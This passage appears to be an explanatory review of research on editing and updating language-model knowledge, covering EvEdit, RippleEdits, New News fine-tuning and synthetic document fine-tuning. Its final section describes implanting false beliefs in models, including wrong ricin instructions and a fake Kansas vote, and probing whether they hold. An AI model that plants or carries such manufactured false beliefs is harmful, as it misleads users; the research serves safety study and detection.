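To check this, they told models that one city was near another city in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The probability of the model's top answer fell, apparently more in models that reasoned better. Liu and colleagues treat this drop as lost knowledge. But a person who is told, with no explanation, that Lyon is near Tokyo should become less sure of something they believed, and the drop may have been larger in the better models because they were better at detecting that the edit was odd.

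### Attaching an event to the fact

EvEdit replaces the bare fact with a description of an event that would make it true. For example, "Inter Miami have lent Messi to Inter Milan until June" settles most of the cases in the table above. The description implies an anchor without listing it, because a loan doesn't change the clubs, the leagues or the cities.

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' collection of 21,918 edits that each make a single fact false. GPT-3.5 discarded edits that no future event could bring about and wrote an event for each of the 15,157 that remained. It also wrote five questions with answers for each of 500 of these. One of the five had to be a question the event leaves open, with "I don't know" as the right answer.

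EvEdit prints one item in full. In it, the musician Toko Yasuda is a professional violinist until 2023, discovers a passion for the piano in 2024 and prepares a solo concert for 2025. Four questions ask what she played until 2023, when she discovered her passion, which instrument she now concentrates on and what she is preparing for. A fifth, open question asks how many hours a day she practises. The description answers the first four, so this item tests whether a model has retained the event and hardly tests whether it can infer anything from it.

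Some edits also have no corresponding event. Another item describes a band that formed in Birmingham and then moved to Philadelphia. The original edit was presumably that the band had formed in Philadelphia. No later event can make that true, so GPT-3.5 seems to have substituted a different fact. The same problem arises when an edit corrects a mistaken record, because the correction doesn't report a new event.

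Where an event does fit, it seems to help. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B either the fact alone or the event, and the model was generally more certain of its answers with the event. They had written the questions from the event descriptions, which favours that result, but the result also held when they wrote questions from the facts alone.

### Self-Edit

An event in the prompt takes up space, so Liu and colleagues also developed Self-Edit, a method for training the event into the model. The unedited model reads the event and writes related questions. It then answers them with the event in the prompt, saying "I don't know" where the event doesn't determine the answer. Liu and colleagues then fine-tune the model to respond to each question by reciting the event and giving the answer. They remove the recited event before scoring the response.

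The table shows how well the edited models completed sentences about the events. UniEval, a program that rates text, scored each completion from 0 to 1 for consistency with the event. The figures come from the first version of the paper and exclude the open questions.

| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events | 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.324 | 0.318 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| ROME | 0.331 | 0.310 | – | – |
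| MEMIT | 0.334 | 0.329 | – | – |
| GRACE, better setting | 0.436 | 0.442 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on the descriptions | – | – | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| Event in the prompt | 0.726 | 0.626 | 0.426 | – |
| Self-Edit | 0.512 | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.501 |

GPT-3.5 first split each event into triples for ROME, MEMIT and GRACE, which stores its edits in a separate code book. ROME and MEMIT barely improved on the unedited model and damaged the model's writing. After one ROME edit, the model repeated "UK-based Birmingham" dozens of times.

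Liu and colleagues report that Self-Edit improved consistency by about 56 per cent, a relative figure that matches the rise from 0.320 to 0.501 with 100 events. With a single event, putting the description in the prompt worked much better than Self-Edit. Prompting did worse only when the prompt held 59 events, about as many as fitted. Self-Edit's scores hardly vary with the number of events tested, probably because Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on 100 events even when they tested it on fewer. Self-Edit also made the model's text less natural, lowering its UniEval score from 0.897 to 0.812 with 100 events.

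The open questions test most directly whether a model draws conclusions that an event doesn't support. With Self-Edit, the model answered "I don't know" to only about 30 per cent of them, and about 30 per cent of its "I don't know" answers were right. One question in five was open, so random "I don't know" answers would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The training data may be partly responsible. When the unedited model generated a question about how long Yasuda had played the violin professionally, it answered ten years, a figure that appears nowhere in the event. Self-Edit then trained the model on that answer.

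### Ripple effects from a fixed list

EvEdit leaves it to GPT-3.5 to judge what follows from an event. Cohen and colleagues instead worked out the ripple effects of each edit with hand-written rules. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits and applies six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the singer Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What the edited model should say |
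|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Carminowe is a sibling of Prince under his full name |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

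The last row shows that an edit's scope is hard to determine even for family relations. One of the rules Cohen and colleagues use to generate questions is that siblings have the same mother. Under that rule, giving Prince a new sibling could change his mother to Carminowe's, but their illustration treats his mother's identity as out of scope. Either treatment could be right, depending on whether Carminowe is a half-brother, an adopted child or a long-lost son of Prince's mother, and the edit doesn't specify which.

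Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly. Even so, methods that changed the weights averaged 38 to 66 per cent. Putting the edit in the prompt scored higher, with a 29-point lead over ROME on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. GPT-3, which they tested only with the edit in the prompt, averaged 78 to 90 per cent on the benchmark's three parts, but 31 to 69 per cent on logical generalisation.

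GPT-3 declined to answer those logical questions in 49 of 100 cases that Cohen and colleagues examined. With the edit in LLaMA's prompt, 71 per cent of its failures were also refusals, such as answering "unknown". Refusals count as errors, but some may be sensible, because the prompt asked the model to imagine that a fact were different without explaining how it had changed. A careful reader might well reply that it is unclear what else would be different.

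Later methods try to make the expected changes happen more often. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches Wikidata for patterns that link relations, such as a person's mother being the father's spouse, and asks a language model which patterns generally hold. When an edit matches one, the system has the model fill in the consequence, then edits in both the original fact and the consequence together. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, this method raised logical generalisation from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent on the part of RippleEdits about well-known subjects. The share of edits that took hold fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent, because MEMIT handles several edits to one subject poorly. A variant that corrects this weakness reached 61.5 per cent on logical generalisation, with 98.2 per cent of edits taking hold.

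ChainEdit works out the consequences of an edit beforehand and stores them, so the edited model may have improved by recalling them rather than by inferring more. When Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model knew, the variant scored 19.5 per cent without the stored consequences and 71.0 per cent with them.

ChainEdit also writes in likely consequences as facts, because it accepts rules that the language model calls "usually true". In one example, an edit changes Alice's father to Carol, and the system changes Alice's mother from Rose to Carol's spouse, Mary. That is a good guess if Alice's parents are married to each other. When an edit makes two people siblings, though, either might have joined the other's family, so ChainEdit records both possibilities and leaves the choice to the user.

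### Changes that spread where they shouldn't

An edit can also alter beliefs that have nothing to do with it. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, try to predict where this will happen before anyone edits the model. Their method, CLaRE, measures the angle between the model's internal states for two facts at one middle layer. The smaller the angle, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other.

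Baser and colleagues collected 11,427 facts and tested five editing methods on three models, with 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. The rank correlation between CLaRE's score and the actual disturbance ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. For GradSim, an earlier measure from *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), it ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. GradSim compares how the model's weights would have to change to learn each fact, and takes about 2.7 times as long to compute.

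CLaRE's correlations may be lower in ordinary use, because Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of disturbance, which makes a correlation easier to detect. The score also measures only how much an answer will shift, not whether it should. It would flag Messi's league, which should change after a transfer, in the same way as an unrelated fact that happened to lie close to the edited one inside the model.

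Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured wanted and unwanted changes together. Across five existing methods on GPT-J, edits spread to 62.5 per cent of the related facts that should have changed, but also changed 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Spreading an edit conflicts with containing it, because an update strong enough to reach related facts can easily reach their neighbours too.

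Their own method plans all the new values before it touches the weights. In the notation used earlier for locate-then-edit methods, W is the current weights and kᵢ the key of the i-th fact that should change. Let vᵢ be the new value planned for it. The method chooses the values that minimise

Σᵢ −log P(new answerᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ﹤ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum rewards values that produce the new answers. The second penalises large changes, more heavily when dᵢ is high, which means the fact's key closely resembles that of something the edit should preserve. The third pushes the new values of two changing facts closer together when sᵢⱼ is large, which means their keys are similar. The constants α and β set the balance between the sums. If the planned values still fail to produce the intended answers, the system does not make the edit. Huang and colleagues report gains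 of at least 7.0 per cent on RippleEdits' measures of spread and preservation.

The method requires facts to be sorted in advance into those an edit should affect and those it shouldn't, and it sorts them using rules and prompts much like ChainEdit's. Better control over how far an edit spreads is useful, but someone still has to decide how far it should spread.

### When there is no single correct set of changes

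Hase and colleagues doubt that the decision always has one right answer. In one of their examples, a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. Philosophers have proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but they don't agree on how to measure similarity. So nobody can say what probability the model should now give to Obama being American, and many other edits raise the same problem.

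A description of an event in which Trudeau took American citizenship would settle that case, so EvEdit answers the objection to that extent. It also supplies some of the context that Hase and colleagues find missing from ordinary edits, although a description still leaves out who is reporting the event and how far to trust them.

Background beliefs are harder to deal with. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects one thinks remain unseen. The apple proves the claim if it was the last object and every raven so far was black, but it is almost no evidence if there are billions more objects to see. Two people with different background beliefs can therefore rationally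 draw different conclusions from the same apple, and so can two models from the same edit.

Differences in prior beliefs seldom matter much for facts. Nearly everyone who knows football believes that Inter Milan play in Serie A, so they should draw the same conclusion about Messi's league when they hear of his transfer. The expected rise in ticket revenue, however, depends on what a model already believes about empty seats and prices. Describing the transfer in more detail won't make two models agree on that rise unless the description also covers seats and prices.

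Tendencies also fit badly into a theory built on deduction. Liu and colleagues count a statement as known if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, which must be more than one half. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent, and the model gives higher ticket revenue, higher shirt sales and a new sponsor a probability of 80 per cent each. Each statement counts as known. But if the three are independent, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so their combination doesn't count as known. This conflicts with deduction, in which anyone who accepts three statements must also accept their combination.

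The alternative is to limit an event's implications to what is certain. "I don't know" would then be the right answer about ticket revenue, since a transfer doesn't guarantee that revenue will rise. ELKEN puts that question in scope, with "rise" as the expected answer.

### What a probabilistic standard would require

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world in which the right degree of confidence is known exactly. They took names and relations from Wikidata and decided which properties make others likely, so that where people studied, for instance, affects their probable occupation. They trained a model of 83 million weights on 204 million tokens of text about this world, and it memorised over 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, which calculates what a rational reader should believe:

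P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school)

with the sum running over all the schools the person might have attended. An edit changes the probabilities of the schools, and the formula gives the new probabilities of the occupations.

In one test, an edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university, which should have changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician". The language model gave the new university but didn't change the occupation. Across all edits that should have changed a likely consequence, it gave the new fact correctly 100 per cent of the time and the new consequence 1 per cent of the time. The average gap between its probabilities for those consequences and the rational probabilities grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

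This is the most direct evidence on whether an edit to the weights carries through to a tendency. However, Hase and colleagues tried only one editing method, a light form of fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Their world is also much simpler than a football club's finances. It has five dependencies, all known in advance, and the Bayesian model learned their strength from the same text as the language model.

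For a real model and a real event, a tester would first have to find out the model's background beliefs, for example by asking the unedited model how likely higher revenue is if Messi joins and if he doesn't. The tester would also have to state how strong the edit is. Hase and colleagues give each edit a weight, as if the reader had seen the new fact a certain number of times, whereas most benchmarks treat every edit as certain. If the news affects revenue only through the transfer, the averaging rule for consistent forecasts implies that the model's new probability of higher revenue should be the mean of its two answers, weighted by how likely the transfer now is.

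Suppose a model initially gives a probability of 0.8 if he joins and 0.5 if he doesn't, and a fairly trustworthy report makes the transfer 90 per cent likely. Its new answer should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. A second model, which treats the stadium as nearly always full, starts with 0.55 and 0.5 and should end at about 0.55. If both do this, they have revised their beliefs correctly, but a test with one reference answer would hide the difference between their starting assumptions. To decide whether 0.8 or 0.55 was the better starting point, the tester would need evidence from outside either model about how often Inter Milan's stadium has empty seats.

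Someone would also have to decide when a model may stop checking for further consequences. Hase and colleagues point out that people don't pursue every consequence of a surprising observation before moving on, and that a model with other work to do shouldn't either. They suggest that comparisons of editing methods should at least give each method the same amount of computation, which hardly any comparisons had done.

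## New News: fine-tuning models so that they can use what they read

If a model doesn't have time to work out an edit's consequences while answering a question, it could do so beforehand and then train on what it wrote. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka tested this idea, which they called System-2 fine-tuning after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. They wanted a model trained on a news item to answer questions about it as well as a model that has the item in its prompt.

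### A new operation and a president's coin

The dataset has 75 short news items, 15 each in mathematics, coding, discoveries, leaderboards (records of various kinds) and events. Each item has five questions with four options each. Park and colleagues wrote almost everything by hand, because OpenAI's reasoning models produced vague news and questions that gave away their own answers. Most questions include a wrong option that a model might choose if it relied on out-of-date knowledge. For example, after an invented sprinter breaks the 100 metres record, the options for the fastest man still include Usain Bolt. Old knowledge therefore tends to produce wrong answers, whereas on ELKEN's tendency questions it often produces right ones.

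One mathematics item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and the model has to compute the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is (3 + 4) · 4, or 28. It needs only the definition and some arithmetic, and no further information could overturn the result.

One events item reports that Donald Trump, as president, launched a meme coin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or a famous name. The question is whether it is plausible for an American president to do this, and the expected answer is yes, because Trump already has. To answer correctly, a model has to give one report more weight than a sensible general expectation about how presidents behave. Most of the dataset is invented, but Trump did launch such a coin in January 2025, after Alibaba had released the Qwen 2.5 models that Park and colleagues tested. A newer model would probably already know about it.

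### Plain fine-tuning against the prompt

Park and colleagues used six Qwen 2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With the news in the prompt, the four models with at least 3 billion parameters scored highly, but the two smallest often answered incorrectly. The scores of those two therefore had little room to fall when the models learned the news another way.

For plain fine-tuning, each training example was a short conversation in which a user asked about a topic and the assistant replied with the news item. Only the framing around the item varied. Each item had 1,024 of these conversations, and training made four passes over them, so the model was trained on the same sentence 4,096 times.

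After fine-tuning on the news, the larger models did far worse in every domain than they had with the news in the prompt. One news item is that Git, a program for managing versions of code, can now merge changes with the help of AI. After training on it, the 32-billion-weight model still reasoned that Git has no such feature. These results fit the very low scores that Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned models got on ELKEN's factual questions.

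But plain fine-tuning was a weak baseline in this form. Park and colleagues tested each run at 11 points, including one before any training, and used the best score. For the small models, the best score often came from the untrained version. By the end of training, the score for plain fine-tuning had almost always dropped to zero. Random guessing would earn 25 per cent, so a zero suggests that the models had stopped giving answers the scoring program could read, perhaps because they had learned to recite. Too much repetition can't explain the whole gap, because at the first test after training began, a model had seen each item only about 50 times.

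### Paraphrases, implications, and questions with answers

System-2 fine-tuning keeps the amount of training the same but replaces the repeated sentence with text that the model writes with the news in its prompt. Park and colleagues compared three kinds of such text.

For paraphrases, New News prompts the model to reword the news without leaving anything out, then to reword it again in a different style, until there are ten versions. Each training example pairs a request for information about the topic with one of these versions or the original.

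The same procedure, with a different instruction, produces implications. The model writes a paragraph about what the news would lead to, then more paragraphs about other aspects. Given an item in which the European Union dissolves, the largest model predicted new trade barriers, higher prices, volatile exchange rates and less money for social programmes. Such effects would tend to follow from a dissolution, and the model inferred them by common sense.

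In Park and colleagues' question-and-answer method, Self-QA, the model writes questions about the news and answers them with the news in its context, much as in Liu and colleagues' Self-Edit. The Self-QA model reasons step by step before answering and is told to act as if it had known the news all along. The training example contains only the question and the answer, without the recitation of the event that comes first in Self-Edit.

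Training on questions and answers worked best across domains and model sizes. Implications also helped, but paraphrases had little effect in the 14-billion-weight model. In mathematics and coding, the larger models trained on questions and answers scored almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. More of the gap remained in events, discoveries and leaderboards. The paper shows these accuracies in charts, with no table of exact figures. Small differences between domains would mean little, because each domain has only 75 questions and one question is worth 1.3 percentage points. A model that has not learned an item will also probably miss several of its five questions.

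The model's own questions may cover mathematics better than they cover events. There are few things to ask about addiplication, and a few hundred practice questions will include most of them. An event has many more possible consequences. In one news item, Puerto Rico becomes the 51st American state, and one question is which states have two-word names that don't contain "New", "North", "South" or "West". A model is unlikely to have practised that, so it has to connect the news with the list of states itself. Park and colleagues found that the generated questions were very similar to the test questions in the same domain, though not word-for-word copies.

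Old beliefs could also interfere, since a model has many about presidents but none about addiplication. However, models have firm beliefs about Git and Python too, and coding was one of the domains that improved most. A later test with another model family weakens any general explanation based on common sense. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on questions and answers, matched or beat its prompted score in discoveries and events. The remaining gap may therefore have more to do with the Qwen models than with the kind of inference.

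Park and colleagues trained each of the six Qwen models on questions and answers written by each of the six, to separate the quality of the training text from a model's ability to learn from it. In mathematics and coding, training succeeded only when both the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it were capable. A larger model could learn from a smaller model's text and outperform it, but the two smallest models did not catch up even with as much computation as the 14-billion-weight model had used.

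### What the events questions ask

The remaining gap in events would be good evidence about common sense only if the questions depended on it. The paper prints seven of the 75 events questions:

| News | Question | Expected answer | What a model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump launched a meme coin | Is it plausible for a president to launch one? | Yes, Trump already has | The news |
| Trump launched a meme coin | Which statement about meme coins is true? | A US president once launched one | The news, or elimination |
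| An AI system became mayor of Helsinki | Who is the mayor of Helsinki? | An AI system | The news |
| An asteroid closed all South Pole research stations | Why are the stations closed? | An asteroid hit | The news |
| Puerto Rico became a state | Which states have certain two-word names? | Rhode Island and Puerto Rico | The news and a list of states |
| Japan Airlines flies the first supersonic airliner since Concorde | Who flew the first one? | British Airways and Air France | Older knowledge |
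| The European Union dissolved | Did people widely expect this? | No, it surprised many | A reasonable guess |

Four of the seven questions nearly restate the news. The correct option for the question about whether a presidential meme coin is plausible includes the fact that Trump has launched one, though the question sounds broader. A model that has stored the news sentence can match it to that option without inferring what else a president's coin might lead to.

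The other meme-coin question doesn't require the news. Its wrong options are that meme coins have existed since the 1960s, that they are generally not considered cryptocurrencies, and that they can run only on the Ethereum network. Someone who knew a little about cryptocurrency could reject all three and choose the option about the president by elimination. After training on implications, the 7-billion-weight model rejected all three. It then rejected the option about the president too, for lack of a verified case, and finally chose the one about the 1960s. It had not learned the event, so its answer doesn't show how it would reason from an event it had learned.

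The question about the European Union has a similar weakness, because its wording reveals that the union has dissolved. A 7-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning answered it correctly without being given the news.

Puerto Rico's place in the list of states is a real consequence, but it is certain. None of the seven questions is about whether something will rise or fall. Such a question could be whether more politicians would launch coins, or whether trading would increase on Solana, the network that Trump's coin uses. The paragraphs that the models wrote about the end of the European Union are closer to that kind of prediction than any of the printed questions about events.

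Some of the discoveries questions are about less direct consequences of the news. In one, the news is that a chimpanzee has regrown a limb, and the question is what genetic engineering might plausibly achieve soon. The expected answer is to give other mammals the genes for regrowing limbs. Questions with a looser link to the news are also harder to mark. In another example, the news is that there is proof of life on Mars, and the question is what Elon Musk's spaceship will find there. The expected answer is presumably extraterrestrial life, but "Martian soil" is also an option, and a safer prediction.

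### Showing the news first

Park and colleagues also tried a training format in which the assistant repeats the news before the question and answer, much as a textbook gives a definition before using it. This removed almost all the benefit of question-and-answer training at every model size, and did the same for training on paraphrases and implications. They call this effect *contextual shadowing*.

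Their explanation is that the model has nothing left to learn from the answer. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for a given answer is

loss = −log P(answer | everything before it)

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 without the news and 0.95 with it. The loss is about 3.0 without the news and 0.05 with it. When the news is in the context, training barely needs to change the weights because the model can already find the answer there, so the model does not learn to answer without the news.

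This result also suggests that the question-and-answer method does more than teach the answer format. It gives a model practice in reasoning and then stating a final answer, but the shadowed version gives the same practice and hardly helps. Practice with the format may still explain some of the method's lead over paraphrases and implications, which train the model to reply with a paragraph. The scoring program accepted only answers labelled in a particular way, and at least one model trained on paraphrases named the right discoverer of a new planet without the label.

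Other experiments also show that the context in which a model learns a fact affects how it can use that fact later. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) kept the training sentences the same while shifting the model's internal state towards the one that a differently worded request would produce. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised accuracy from 48 to 99 per cent on a wording not used to construct the shift.

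### When training spoils the prompt

Training on the news can also make a model worse at using the same news in a prompt. In the events domain, as the 7-billion-parameter model got better at answering from memory, it became less accurate when the news item was in its prompt. Park and colleagues named this the "curse of overexposure" and saw it in most of their runs, including those with plain fine-tuning, but could not identify its cause. Longer training often restored the lost ability.

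The damage seems fairly specific. Question-and-answer training barely changed the 7- and 14-billion-weight models' scores on general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, except that the larger model's arithmetic score fell slightly after it trained on discoveries. The damage matters most for a system that both trains on news and retrieves it, because retrieval could work less well for the items the model has studied.

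### Models that write their own training text

Several later studies also have a model write text with new information in its context, then train the model on that text. This generally works better than training on the original text, but most of the studies test logical deductions or recall.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested deductions with nonsense words, so that common sense could not help. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, a model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash made these deductions much better with the training sentences in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Another test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. When the training text always put the name before the description, the model could almost never give the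 name from the description after fine-tuning, but it nearly always could with the text in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model reword and reverse each sentence and infer links between each document and all the others. Adding the results to the training data closed most of the gap between fine-tuning and putting the documents in the prompt, and in many cases made fine-tuning the better method. The hardest questions were about a category for which the training data gave only the larger group it belonged to. Putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped with these either. Training on a document's sentences separately often worked much better than training on the whole document. Contextual shadowing would predict this, because earlier sentences make later ones easier to guess.

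A model can also learn which training text is worth writing. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B passages from a reading-comprehension test and had it write several sets of implications for each. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set, saw which copy best answered questions without the passage, and trained the model to write more text like the winning set. After two rounds, each on 50 passages, accuracy without the passage was as follows, in per cent:

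| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Implications after the two rounds (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

As in *New News*, training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on text the model had learned to write raised accuracy by 14 points over no training, slightly more than training on text from the much stronger GPT-4.1. But the test questions ask for things the passage states, and the most successful "implications" tended to break the passage into simple facts. Rewarding recall does not encourage the model to write about distant consequences. When Zweiger and colleagues taught the model one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones also gradually fell.

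In *PASTA* (2026), too, adding more question-and-answer pairs improved accuracy more than adding reworded text did. Accuracy reached 82 per cent with 500 pairs for each source text. The test questions again came from the source texts.

### Copying the prompted model's probabilities

Context distillation trains the model to match its own probabilities, where Park and colleagues' method trains it on finished answers. A teacher has the news in its prompt and a student, usually a copy of the same model, does not. In the version that *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes, the student writes an answer, and training reduces

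Σ KL( student's next word given the question ‖ teacher's next word given the news and the question )

The sum is over the words of the answer. For each word, KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, given the answer so far.

Training the student on answers it writes itself often helps, because those answers reflect the situations it will face in use, but it can hurt when the documents are new. On two sets of questions about documents, *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that learning from the student's answers was consistently worse than learning from the teacher's, especially when the document contained something the student could not have guessed. For example, a student without information about Messi's transfer will seldom write a sentence that puts him in Milan, so the teacher's feedback will seldom cover what follows from the move.

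In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides* (2026), one such method reached 89 per cent on new facts when the teacher had both an article and a worked answer, compared with 75 per cent when the teacher had only the article. But according to the same paper, worked solutions can make a model worse at combining new rules, and its accuracy on practice questions doesn't reveal this. That is a serious concern for inferring implications, which usually requires a model to combine the news with something else.

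*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) is a faster alternative. It trains a separate network that turns a document into a small set of added weights in under a second. Its developers acknowledge that methods that store knowledge in the weights, including theirs, generally still do worse than putting the document in the prompt.

Newer tests use more realistic information, but they mostly measure whether the model has learned it. The news test in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has 400 questions about events after the models' training, reworded so that memorising a phrase is not enough to answer them. *AutoDataBench* (2026) has models write lessons for Talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained only on text published before 1931, then checks which later facts Talkie has learned. *Do Language Models Robustly Acquire New Knowledge?* does test chains of several facts, using an artificial network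 of knowledge. It found that models could retrieve single new facts but struggled to reason across them, and that putting the facts in the prompt also helped less as the chains grew longer.

None of these tests includes a directional prediction, but ELKEN's tendency questions could supply one. A model would write questions and answers about a peace deal and be fine-tuned on them. Then, with the deal left out of its prompt, it would predict what will happen to the region's economy. Its predictions before training would show how much it could have guessed, and its predictions with the deal in the prompt would show how much training could improve on those guesses.

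## Teaching models false facts through synthetic documents

Park and colleagues trained a model on questions that the model itself had written about a short news item. Synthetic document fine-tuning also starts from a single claim, but trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbooks and reports that treat the claim as true. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), Wang, Griffin and colleagues described the method as a tool for safety research. In one application, they taught models wrong instructions for making dangerous things such as the poison ricin. When they then tricked the models into answering, the models almost always gave the wrong instructions.

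Slocum and colleagues used the method to implant 24 false facts, one at a time, and applied their three tests of belief depth to each.

### Writing a world around one claim

The first step is to describe a world in which the claim is true. In the example that both papers use, professional bakers use frozen butter and preheat the oven to 450°F (232°C) for a cake, although real recipes usually call for 350°F (177°C). The description takes several paragraphs and covers background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues want this much detail partly because a bare claim doesn't settle what else would change. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the year might change length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. EvEdit uses event descriptions for the same reason.

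A language model then reduces the description to a set of key facts. For each fact, it lists the types of document that might mention it, proposes specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues produced 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document both make the model less likely to bring up cakes in unrelated conversations. The model receives the tag as input but is not trained to produce it.

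The documents worked best when they agreed with the description and stated the claim clearly. Their realism and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in them mattered much less. Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened belief. They later found that a bug had kept the description from the model writing the first drafts, so revision had been fixing contradictions caused by the bug. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly.

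### Cakes at 450 degrees

The first test is whether the model uses the implanted fact when nobody asks about it directly. Slocum and colleagues had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several guesses together. The false fact can affect this estimate only if the model infers that hotter ovens wear out sooner and so cost more to maintain. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

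The second test challenges the belief. In one version, the prompt says that the model has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find the error in a passage that states the false fact. In a third, a second model argues against the fact over four turns. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and encouraged it to reason for longer. One response about cakes mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer, after nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning by their count. Across the six facts, longer reasoning made almost no difference, and the model switched between the false fact and the true one while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

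For the third test, Slocum and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a statement is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the statement. They trained the probe on 200 statements about unrelated topics, such as whether a named organisation is a company, and then applied it to statements about the implanted facts. The cake fact, for example, would pass if the probe classified "450°F" as true and "350°F" as false. Most implanted facts passed, but the most blatantly false group, which includes the cake fact, passed less reliably.

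A second kind of probe misclassifies implanted falsehoods less often. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Including implanted true facts stops the probe from succeeding merely by recognising what the model learned from synthetic documents. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

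### Prompts and weight edits on the same tests

To compare the method with prompting, Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each false fact and kept the best. Prompted models used the false fact in other tasks about as readily as models trained on documents, but they often gave it up under pressure. One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022. When told to answer from what it actually believed, the prompted model correctly replied that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on documents repeated the false result.

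Slocum and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that prompting doesn't change what a model believes. But dropping a prompted claim isn't necessarily a defect when the aim is to give a model news. The claim in the prompt was false, and the model was right to drop it when told to be suspicious. Prompted facts also passed the first kind of probe, so that probe can't be measuring only beliefs that a model keeps when challenged.

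AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, was the locate-then-edit method in the comparison, and it did poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a story without the rest. It replaces one object with another, as in "the optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F", so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into single sentences of that form. A short sentence such as "the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent" leaves out which amendment it was, but a longer one blurs the internal representation that the method edits. Ren and colleagues had a similar problem when they split ELKEN's events into triples. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each sentence didn't consistently improve its results, so the amount of training text alone doesn't explain the gap.

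### Facts that contradict what everyone knows

Slocum and colleagues sorted the 24 facts into four groups by plausibility. The table summarises how well each group held after training on documents.

| Group | Example | Use in other tasks | Under challenge | Harder probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | An uprising against Syria's Assad in December 2024 failed | Yes | Held | Missed |
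| Recent event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes | Mostly held | Caught |
| Blatant falsehood | Cakes bake at 450°F | Less reliably | Often gave way | Caught |

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems because the real events in that group, such as Assad's fall, were surprising, so the false version was often more plausible. Even the unedited model tended to favor the false version.

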